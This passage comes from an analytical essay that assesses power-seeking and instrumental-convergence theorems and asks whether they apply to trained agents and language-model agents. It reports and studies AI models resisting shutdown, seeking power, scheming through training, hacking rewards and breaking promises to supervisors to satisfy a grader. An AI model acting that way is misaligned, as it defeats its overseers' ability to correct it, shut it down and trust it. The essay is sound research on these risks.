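The fifth assumption is less demanding than it sounds. If an agent reaches a state at step k and stays there, its discounted number of visits is

V = γ^(k−1) + γ^k + γ^(k+1) + ... = γ^(k−1) / (1 − γ)

This exceeds 1 when γ^(k−1) is greater than 1 − γ. The agent can therefore be quite short-sighted if there is somewhere to go nearby:

| Step at which the agent reaches the state | Discount rate must exceed |
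|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

At a discount rate of 0.9, every state that the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in counts towards n. A state that it can revisit only every other step counts only at a higher discount rate. If the agent first reaches such a state at step 2, the rate must be at least 0.62, compared with 0.50 if it could stay there.

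These low thresholds depend on how Krakovna and Kramar model shutdown. They count the shutdown reward only once, which gives staying on a large advantage from the start. In Turner and colleagues' environments, an agent that shuts down collects the reward of the shutdown state at every later step. With that change, shutdown would also be worth 1/(1 − γ) times its reward. A state that takes longer to reach than shutdown could then not make up for the delay at any γ below 1, so a swap would no longer be certain to change the agent's choice.

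The agent in this proof may have learned the wrong goal, but in the new situation it still follows the optimal policy for that goal. The proof assumes both that the agent's goal fits its training and that the agent pursues that goal perfectly where it has no experience. *The Veto Variable* describes the result as moving the idealisation "from optimality to training-compatibility" without removing it, but the proof still assumes optimality as well. So all the earlier ways of falling short of optimality apply here too. An agent that learned to value the charging bay may not find its way there, or may not look far enough ahead to notice it.

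Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that formal arguments of this kind need substantial further assumptions to support concerns about existential risk. He notes that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that these may conflict with its survival. Such goals can also be compatible with the training data. They make up a small part of the training-compatible set only because the set also includes every other way of assigning rewards to the new states. The result therefore depends on whether we can treat the learned goal as a random draw from that set.

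Turner raised a different objection in a 2023 exchange with Krakovna, doubting that trained networks pursue a single reward function at all. He had been studying a network that steers a mouse through mazes to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending partly on distances within the maze. Turner and his collaborators suspected that several competing heuristics described this behavior better than one fixed goal, though they didn't rule out a simple reward function that would fit.

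Krakovna replied that she would still expect a system with such motivations to seek power to some extent, since power is useful for most of them. That may be right, but her expectation is informal and the theorem does not cover it. Others in the discussion noted that a policy can be optimal for some reward function without representing that function internally. A weak form of the assumption therefore still holds, since the proof only requires the agent to behave as if it had the goal. Turner answered that we can nearly always find a reward function that fits behaviour after the fact, but that this doesn't help predict what an agent will do next.

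### Reward as a training signal

Turner's doubts came from a broader change of mind about what rewards do. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. He also argued that a reward function strengthens or weakens whatever the network was doing, and should not be read as a statement of how good different outcomes are.

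The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, shows what he means. After the agent takes action a in state s, the algorithm changes the network's weights w by

Δw = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability fastest. R is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant. The reward only sets how far the weights move. The network need not receive R as an input or contain any estimate of it. (Newer algorithms such as PPO replace R with a measure of how much better the action turned out than expected.)

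Turner's example is a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin because a person presses a button each time it does. The button strengthens the computations that were active at the time, which were probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no particular reason to seize it, because thoughts about the button played no part in its earlier successes.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that goes along with reward as strongly as it selects for getting a lot of reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Krakovna and Kramar find the same ambiguity in CoinRun.

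The essay also rejects arguments based on theorems that algorithms such as value iteration converge on an optimal policy. Value iteration covers every state, so if drugs on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, it would eventually produce an agent that travels there to take them. Real agents don't explore that thoroughly, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so the theorems' conditions don't hold. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment.

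Instrumental convergence is still relevant. Turner relies on it to explain why a robot that cares about tidying would leave the button alone, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about, and less rubbish would then end up in the bin. By his account, most other learned goals would give a robot the same reason to protect itself from such a change. The essay instead undermines the step from "this policy is optimal for the reward function" to "training on the reward function will produce this policy".

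### Turner's verdict on the theorems

That step matters far more to the first power-seeking paper than to the second. When Turner announced the 2022 paper online in February 2023, he called optimal policies a "red herring" for alignment and said he thought the new results, unlike the old ones, had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes. In May 2023 he put a warning at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the 2019 post that introduced the original theorems. He still considered the post beautiful and technically correct, but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. He added that the later paper had moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically.

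His reason fits the argument, because the training criterion depends only on whether swapping rewards swaps the behaviour that training produces. It makes no difference whether the agent wants the reward, wants something that accompanied it, or has habits that the reward reinforced. If rewarding swords produces agents that fetch swords, training is retargetable in the relevant way even if no agent represents its reward. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely, to describe a trained agent's goals, and that a trained agent may not go on maximising reward in new situations.

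Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had earlier made a similar criticism to Turner. Ngo argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex, and that a randomly initialised network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck long before it had anything like a goal. Turner disagreed at the time, defending optimal agents as a simplified first case. He later wrote that Ngo had been right and that not listening to him had been a serious error. He still thought the theorems offered interesting insights into agents that plan with their own utility function.

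He later thought less of the second paper. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he described both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" and said that he had misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems. He objected that counting how many functions have a property doesn't show whether training will produce one of them. The objection applies to retargetability as much as to optimality, since both papers count members of orbits. It doesn't affect the proofs, which are only about the counts.

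Turner's essay is also limited to language models that first learn to predict text and then go through light reinforcement learning from human feedback. It explicitly excludes systems that developers train to act autonomously. When a commenter asked about training powerful models for a very long time on the outcomes of tasks in varied environments, Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea because training for agency might well produce it, although he didn't think disaster would follow by default.

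### Later evidence on reward-seeking

When language models became known for reward hacking, people asked Turner whether his 2022 essay had been wrong. He answered that most of these cases involve gaming a task, whereas the essay was about agents that pursue the reward signal itself. In one Anthropic experiment, a model that could rewrite its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

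But Turner also withdrew one of his arguments, that an agent starts reinforcement learning without any concept of reward and so forms other motivations first. A language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can reinforce thoughts about it from the start. He now thinks a model's direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

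In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far models act on their beliefs about what earns reward. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, as valuing honesty, and the other described it as valuing task completion by any means. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

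They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader valued completion, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader valued honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. Further training raised the effect of the belief from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding evaluations, the late version was also more inclined to follow the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

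This is evidence against a strong reading of Turner's essay, at least for language models, because the late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed would earn reward. The result doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it pursues a grader's approval as a means to some other aim. Turner's test is whether an agent reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The promise experiment didn't separate the two, because the grader was said to reward completion.

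The experiment is also relevant to the speculation that better training makes agents easier to redirect. The late version was much easier to redirect than the early one, and the researchers redirected it by changing a belief, without having to change the reward function and repeat the original training. In such a model, retargetability is again partly a property of the policy. But the model was choosing between keeping a promise and finishing a task, so we can't tell from this result whether the same method could switch a model between accepting shutdown and avoiding it.

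## From most parameter settings to a particular agent

Every theorem so far, including Krakovna and Kramar's result for trained agents, counts how many members of an orbit lead to a given choice. Turner and colleagues compare this to an election in which each member has one vote. As they acknowledge, some members may be more likely than others, so we can't infer what a particular agent will probably do, even from a large majority, without also knowing how likely each member is.

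Suppose that n members of an orbit favour survival for every one that favours shutdown, with no ties. Suppose also that the process that produces the agent is k times as likely to pick a given member that favours shutdown as a given member that favours survival. The agent then survives with probability n/(n + k). If n is 999, that probability is 99.9 per cent when k is 1 and 50 per cent when k is 999. The theorems put a lower limit on n but do not constrain k. The value of k could even be below 1, because developers rarely reward a machine for switching itself off, and most of the tasks they do reward require it to be running.

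### Adding up probabilities instead of votes

Counting votes also has a technical flaw, which came up earlier with the rule that has three settings. Here are the probabilities again, with their totals:

| Ending | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1 |
| Cherry | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 1 |
| Apple | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

Each ending beats the one below it by two settings to one, and the apple beats the ghost by the same margin, so the cycle remains even if we require a two-to-one majority instead of a bare majority.

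We can avoid cycles by adding up the probabilities in each orbit. Under this definition, an agent tends to choose B over A if B's total is at least as high as A's in every orbit. Totals are ordinary numbers, so they can't form a cycle, and in this example all three are equal. For an n-fold tendency, we leave out the orbit members that make A and B equally likely and require B's total over the rest to be at least n times A's. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), an online post about which information agents with different goals would choose to keep, uses this summed form.

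The summed version requires a stronger kind of retargetability: whenever A is ahead of B by some margin, the permutation must put B ahead of A by at least as much. This condition fails for the rule under which Pac-Man dies for certain on a 1 and has a 51 per cent chance of surviving on each of the other five numbers, because swapping the 1 for another number turns a lead of 1 for the ghost into a lead of only 0.02 for the fruit. Over all six numbers, the totals are 3.45 for death and 2.55 for survival, so the summed version correctly favours death where the vote was misleading.

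The flaw doesn't affect the original theorem when the orbit's members are single reward functions, because each action is then either optimal or not, so counting and adding give the same result. Turner and colleagues warn of a related mistake, which is to combine separate claims about most distributions. Most distributions of reward functions give the shutdown state less POWER than the left room, and most give the left room less than the right room, but these may not be the same distributions, so it doesn't follow that both comparisons hold for most distributions.

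A total over an orbit is still an equally weighted average of its members, so we can't learn anything about k from the repair.

### Dreamland

The count also depends on how we divide the outcomes. Thorstad shows this by replacing the shutdown state in the eight-state environment with a large region he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless activity inside the machine, such as counting sheep.

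If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem now implies that going there is best for most goals. With independent uniform rewards and a discount rate close to 1, shutdown was best for 24 per cent of goals. Suppose we replace shutdown with 96 dream states, in any of which the agent can stay. Including the two inner states of each room, there are now 100 states where the agent could spend its time. For 96 per cent of goals, the state with the highest reward is in Dreamland, so going there is best for at least 96 per cent of goals.

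Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers can remove the danger just by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are all much alike, and would value them much as it values being off. He has some sympathy with the second answer. But if 96 states can count for no more than one, he argues, then we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

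The first option is harder to accept than it looks, because a robot built to collect cans would find none in Dreamland and would stay out however many states there were. Dreamland attracts agents whose rewards are assigned at random across all states, and nobody would build such an agent to do a job. The danger therefore remains despite Thorstad's easy fix, but only if we drop the assumption that the agent's goal is drawn at random. The can robot avoids shutdown because it can't collect cans while it is off, and we know that from its goal without counting anything.

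The best reply on the second option is to count only outcomes that the agent distinguishes. If it values all the dream states equally, we treat them as one outcome and permute values among the remaining outcomes. The proofs still work, but the thousands of final screens in Pac-Man may also reduce to a few outcomes. An agent that cares only whether Pac-Man is alive or dead distinguishes two outcomes, and of its two possible orderings, one favors each outcome. We can then no longer determine n from the environment alone, because it depends on what the agent cares about, which we had hoped not to need to know.

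### Values the agent could have had

Thorstad next objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on permuted versions of them. Turner and colleagues point out that their theorems hold even if we know exactly which reward function an agent has. But in that case we can work out the agent's best policy directly, and the other members of the orbit add no information about it.

Perhaps the idea is that the agent could easily have had different values, so one that accepts shutdown does so only by luck. Thorstad tests this on his own values, assigning 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of permutations that favour a crime from a half to three-quarters (18 of 24), but it doesn't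 make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

He made a similar point about developers in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). We want to know what will happen given the choices designers will really make, but the theorems describe what might happen if designers used no judgement. He says designers may well find it hard to choose a good reward function, but that claim needs a separate argument.

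Krakovna and Kramar's restriction to goals that fit the training data is the best available answer. They permute only the rewards of states that the agent never encountered in training. Thorstad presumably received a lot of feedback about hurting people as he grew up, but their agent has received none about the states it can reach by refusing to shut down.

The training record can't rule out goals that swap the rewards of unseen states, but that doesn't make all these goals equally likely. Someone who gets his first chance to forge a will doesn't decide at random, because what he learned about stealing carries over. Whether a network's training carries over to unseen states in a similar way depends on how the network generalises.

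### The same argument applied to addition

We can check how well this kind of counting predicts generalisation in cases where we already know the answer. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) does this with a closely related argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal later. According to the argument, many goals would lead a system to scheme and few would make it honest, so training will probably produce a schemer.

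The test case is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get all the training examples right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the remaining problems right. If training had picked one of them at random, the network would have been useless on new problems, but it learned to add.

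This isn't because training can't reach bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These bad networks had parameters close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

Krakovna and Kramar's argument is uncomfortably similar to the addition example, because it reassigns rewards among unseen states just as the example reassigns answers among unseen problems. Some evidence also comes from CoinRun, the game they use to show that several goals can fit the same training. When researchers moved the coin in only a couple of per cent of training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin, even though countless stranger goals would have fitted those episodes equally well.

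Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. They say it works for dice because people make dice to be fair. They also put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. That figure needs separate evidence, because showing that an argument for scheming fails doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Their essay gives only brief support for it, such as the remark that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue.

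One commenter under the essay replies that it counts the wrong things. Many different settings of a network's weights can compute the same function, and simple functions have far more settings than complicated ones. If we count settings, addition comes out far ahead and the parody fails. A count over goals, weighted in the same way, could still favor bad ones, because "Pursue whatever happens to be written in this slot" is a short specification that leaves the goal itself to chance. Training wouldn't weed out the bad goals either, because a capable schemer gives the right answers whatever its goal. The commenter grants that this applies only to systems able to scheme, which the CoinRun agents were not.

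A critic answered that the conclusion now depends entirely on the weights. Nearly every guess about a coin's bias is wrong, but after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, a guess of about 0.6 will be very close.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a later online post, uses an old puzzle of Bertrand's. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and then a random straight line is drawn across the circle from edge to edge. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. "Random" therefore has no definite meaning here until we specify how the line is chosen.

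A commenter objected that friendly goals make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals unless we build in very specific information. The post's author replied that only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still thinks that counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train systems. That seems right, because a count is a reasonable place to start when we know nothing else, but we know quite a lot about training.

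The addition example doesn't undermine Turner and Tadepalli's count, because they count the reward functions a developer might supply, not the goals that one training run might instil. A network trained on different answers learns different answers, so training is retargetable in their sense. In their result, k depends on what developers ask for, whereas in Krakovna and Kramar's it depends on how networks generalise.

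### Choosing with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how much would follow if an agent's goal were drawn at random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world might turn out. The numbers are drawn so that each world has the same expected value, high and low values are equally likely, and each world's number is independent of the others. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

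In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. Reflecting all her desires about their average, so that a world worth 3 more than average becomes worth 3 less, reverses her preference, and the reflected desires are exactly as likely as the originals. So if we know only that Sia can either block a shutdown or allow it, and that neither act leaves her with any further choices, she is as likely to prefer allowing it as blocking it.

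When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, she can be more likely to choose some than others. If we draw her desires from a bell curve, she favours acts that leave less to chance. The best of several options usually has an extreme expected utility, but an uncertain act seldom does, because its expected utility is an average over several worlds. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, another leads to one of two worlds with equal probability, and a third leads to one of four, also with equal probability. Sia chooses them with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent respectively.

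The bias can't get much stronger than that. Gallow proves that with n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1). With three acts the minimum is 25 per cent, so none can ever exceed 50. (These results assume that a world includes which act Sia chose, since she might care about that too.)

The effects are much larger when one choice leads to another. In a game Gallow calls Take or Wait, Sia sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and we draw her desires for them from the same distribution, she waits on the first day with probability 9/10, because the first prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten. This result agrees with those of Turner and colleagues, and it holds whether Sia commits to a plan at the start or decides afresh each day while predicting her later choices.

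However, a bias towards having more choices is different from a bias towards survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she lives, she gets the same choice again. If the game has at most ten rounds, she has eleven plans, one for each number of rounds she might play, and ten of them start with pulling the trigger. If she is equally likely to adopt each plan, she plays at least once with probability 10/11 and survives only 47 per cent of the time.

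The last bias is towards Sia keeping her current desires. Suppose she can either keep them and choose between two prizes later, or first adopt new desires that would make her take prize a. Keeping her desires leaves two worlds open, and changing them leaves one. If the values of the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the more general claim that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

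Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. He also warns against confusing "likelier" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are likelier to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

The weakest part of Gallow's model is the assumption that how much an agent values one world is independent of how much it values another. Any agent with an intelligible goal will value similar worlds similarly, which is the problem Dreamland raised. When readers challenged a draft online, Gallow answered that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked what a better one would be. That is a fair question for anyone who says that most goals favour seeking power.

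Sia is perfectly rational, but not all of these results require that. As in Pac-Man, the bias towards more choices requires an agent to choose among final outcomes, but it needn't choose well. An agent that picks a prize at random and waits for it also waits on the first day nine times out of ten, while one that decides each morning by tossing a coin waits on the first day only half the time. The bias towards leaving less to chance disappears if Sia picks an act at random. The bias towards keeping her desires depends on foresight, because an agent that can't predict what its new desires would make it do has no such reason to refuse them.

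### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney also starts from random goals but assumes less about them. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely a utility function is, no range of utility functions can have zero probability, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then asks what we can predict about a choice between two positions under any distribution that meets these conditions. A convergent goal is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it does so with probability 1.

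He defines power as the range of outcome lotteries an agent can bring about, and compares positions in four ways:

| Position X offers more power than Y if | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and others besides | Strict |
| X offers all of Y's lotteries, with room to shift the odds in every direction | Absolute |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries and others besides | Weak |
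| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, with room to shift the odds in every direction | Strict |

Survival fits the first row if we idealise a little, because a living agent can always do nothing and get the same lottery as a dead one. Money, energy and computing power come closer to the second row, because they make success more likely for almost any aim.

The third row is closest to Turner and colleagues' condition, and it gives only the weak grade because an extra option may not lead more agents to choose the side that offers it. In Tarsney's example, going up gives the first, second and third outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between a lottery with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and another with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one that prefers the second goes down. The extra lottery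 makes going down better only for agents that would have gone down anyway, so going up and going down remain equally likely.

Many positions can't be ranked. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Position X lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Position Y lets it give any one outcome a 3/12 chance and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is easy to please, with nine outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, prefers X because it gets 1 on average from X and 11/12 from Y. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, prefers Y because it gets 1/9 from X and 1/4 from Y.

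Shuffling the utilities doesn't help, because it never turns an easily pleased agent into one that is hard to please. Every agent in the easily pleased orbit favours X, and every agent in the hard-to-please orbit favours Y. Whether a random agent is more likely to choose X or Y depends on how common each kind of agent is, which symmetry doesn't determine. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions can avoid this problem.

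An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when the power available to it is close to absolute. An agent has absolute power if it can bring about any outcome with certainty, and no expected-utility maximiser can do better. Expected utility changes smoothly with the odds, so nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. If an agent's best outcome is worth 1 and it expects 0.3 without power, it would accept up to a 70 per cent risk of an outcome worth 0 to get absolute power, but only up to 5 per cent if it already expected 0.95.

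Tarsney therefore thinks convergence arguments are more informative about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and sacrifice a lot for their position. He adds that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be worrying enough, so we don't need to know the exact odds.

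Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility exactly, and the absolute grade depends on that assumption. Being able to shift the odds may improve an agent's prospects only slightly, and a nearly optimal agent can ignore any improvement smaller than its slack. The argument holds up better for near-absolute power. An agent with a slack of 0.1 still has to choose a position worth 1 over one worth 0.3, provided that it recognises the opportunity. An intrinsic dislike of power would also defeat the absolute grade. Tarsney suggests that the weaker grades might survive this, because if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to like power as to dislike it. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that people have trained to leave power alone, because the training tells us something about its attitude to power.

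### Keeping options open and disempowering people

Showing that an agent will keep its options open falls far short of showing that it will disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that having more POWER means being better able to achieve one's goals, and those goals might be to help people, save the whales or drink green tea. It also matters how far an agent will go to gain power. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking POWER tends to disempower other agents.

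Gallow doubts that an appeal to resources closes the gap. The argument is that an agent that wants many options needs energy and materials, which people could also use to limit what it does. But other thinking beings tend to force decisions on an agent, so a world without people might offer it fewer choices. An attack on humanity could also leave a great deal to chance, because its result would depend on how people responded.

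Tarsney notes that power in his sense doesn't always involve competition. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. People and agents compete for power when they want different things and neither will give way.

A machine that stops people from turning it off is the clearest case of an agent keeping its own options open by taking away someone else's. This is where the theorems come closest to the worry about AI. The conflict could grow, since an agent that expects people to keep trying to turn it off has some reason to weaken them in advance. How strong that reason is depends on what else the agent values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a comparison with nation-states, which seek power without wiping out every competitor, partly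 because they may care at least modestly about people in other countries. They are sympathetic to the suggestion that an AI system might likewise want power, but not enough to seek human extinction.

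## Whether language-model agents meet the assumptions

Many AI agents in use today are language models, and nobody gives a language model a list of utilities. Before asking whether such an agent tends to keep its options open, we have to decide which part of it corresponds to the parameter in the theorems and which part corresponds to the options.

To build a language model, developers first train a network on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model generates text by sampling one token at a time from its predictions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning.

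Developers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop, which *OpenForgeRL* (2026) describes as a Markov decision process. The model gets an instruction and an observation, reasons in writing, and picks an action, such as running a search or editing a file. It then gets the next observation and continues until it completes the task or runs out of steps. In training, the model gets a single reward at the end, based on whether it succeeded. For complex tasks, developers wrap the model in a "harness", a program that supplies tools, planning modes and helper agents and affects how much of the history the model sees.

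### Which parameter and which options

θ could be either the training reward or the user's instruction. The options could be tokens, tool calls or final results, such as the state of a code repository at the end of a run.

| Parameter | Options | Does it make sense to permute the parameter? |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Tokens | Formally yes, but developers rarely care about single tokens, and most swaps would reward gibberish |
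| Training reward | Tool calls | Yes, if developers reward the use of particular tools |
| Training reward | Final results | Yes, if a checker can score each result, but every swap means another training run |
| Instruction | Tokens | Only for requests such as "answer yes or no" |
| Instruction | Tool calls | Yes, for requests to use one tool instead of another |
| Instruction | Final results | Yes, for results that someone can describe and might want |

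The counting theorem could hold in any of these rows, but when the outcomes are tokens or tool calls, it applies only to the choice of next step. If an agent has one command for stopping and 40 other tools, most ways of rewarding a single call will favour something other than stopping, but this has no bearing on whether the agent would resist a shutdown. The theorem is about keeping options open only in the two rows with final results.

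Those two rows also differ in what their counts describe. In an online discussion of the theorems, Elstner pointed out that changing θ in modern reinforcement learning probably means training a new agent, and argued that this makes the theorems a fair bit weaker than they first appear. A count over training rewards therefore describes a family of agents, most of which nobody will build, while a count over instructions can describe a single model, because the same network can receive all of them. We could also record how often users give each instruction and weight the count by those frequencies instead of weighting every instruction equally.

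Turner and Tadepalli did not see how to apply their theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. An agent with internet access operates in an environment close to this.

### Results or next steps

A model trained only to predict text picks each token by how likely it is to come next. Reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities according to the results of the model's actions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) start from the REINFORCE rule but apply the reward from the end of a run to every action in it. If the agent succeeds at step 30, a search it made at step 2 becomes more likely too. The model still picks one token at a time, but its probabilities come to reflect how whole runs turn out, so it need not be short-sighted.

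This rule has no discount rate, so success at the end counts as much for the first step as for the last. Nothing that happens after the run counts. Such training can therefore favour staying on until the task is complete, but it does not reward staying on afterwards.

### Habits and useless keys

Every action in a successful run gets the same credit, including useless ones. This may be why reinforcement learning with tools leads models to make more and more redundant tool calls, as *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) reports. The models stop distinguishing questions that need a search from those they can answer from memory. A training method that compared runs with and without tools cut the calls by 18 per cent and slightly improved accuracy, so many of the calls were unnecessary.

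The broadest of Turner and Tadepalli's results covers decision rules that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. An agent that searches out of habit does not meet that condition. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar habit in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, when it was navigating mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards it.

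In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same maze without a key.

Thorstad argues that language models are unlikely to repeat a well-known failure in which a simple agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He says any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. GPT-OSS-20B went after the key in runs with no door, even though its instructions explained what the key and the door were for. But it still reached the goal in 99 per cent of those runs, so the habit did little harm.

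The attraction of the key works like the fixed bonus we gave to Pac-Man's ghost, except that this bonus goes to something often useful. Violating the assumption about expected utility can therefore make an agent more inclined to pick up resources.

### Targets of unequal difficulty

The theorem for trained agents requires that, if we swap two targets, training produces agents that reach the new target at least as reliably as the old one. Arghal and colleagues tested something close to this for instructions. They rotated, mirrored or transposed 300 mazes, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. By contrast, the mouse network that Turner studied favoured the top-right corner.

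However, all these changes keep the task equally difficult. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Outcomes that require power are often further away than outcomes that don't. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95 per cent of runs when a task takes a few steps but only 30 per cent when it takes hundreds, and failed runs change nothing. Giving the agent a distant target instead of a near one then fails to redirect it, because 70 per cent of its runs fail.

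An agent can also fail to use abilities it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated each model's abilities from subtasks and then checked whether the model used them on the full task. Most models didn't fully use them, especially when they had to gather information. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the distinction between having an ability and using it still matters, because an instruction may not make an agent pursue a target it is able to reach.

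### Instructions that someone could give

A swapped parameter counts only if the agent could actually receive it. For instructions, this excludes nearly everything in some orbits.

An agent asked to write a 1,000-byte file has about 10^2408 possible files to choose from. The instruction "Write exactly this file" works for any of them, because the user can paste the file into the instruction. We can therefore swap one target for another as freely as the theorem requires.

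"Write a program that passes these tests" is different, because a huge number of files would count as a success. Permuting the utilities can turn this set of files into any other set of the same size, and almost none of those sets follow a pattern anyone could describe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible instructions of 1,000 tokens, which is far too few for each set to have its own instruction.

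If we counted only the tasks that people might plausibly give, we would have to work out the ratio n from the tasks themselves rather than from the number of possible files. Most of these tasks require the agent to keep running until it has finished, and some require more. For example, Turner and Tadepalli mention that we would want a robotic mapmaker to prevent its own deactivation.

Standing rules narrow the range further. If a developer begins every instruction with a ban on copying the model to other computers, no permitted swap removes the ban. Turner listed this kind of knowledge about the objective as one way to escape the theorems. He considered it risky because much of the difficulty of alignment is not knowing what a given objective will lead to. The ban also works only if the agent follows it.

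### The exemption for imitation

Turner exempted imitation learning when he first set out the argument from retargetability, because it has no utility function to permute. He expected that demonstrators would rarely seek power in extreme ways and that imitators would copy them. He concluded that developers may want AI systems whose behaviour is harder to redirect, although he also wanted systems capable of very ambitious plans.

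Predicting text is a form of imitation, so the exemption appears to cover a language model before reinforcement learning. But its training text includes tyrants, fraudsters and fictional robots that refuse to be turned off, and a user can ask the model to write as one of them. That instruction redirects the model without a utility function.

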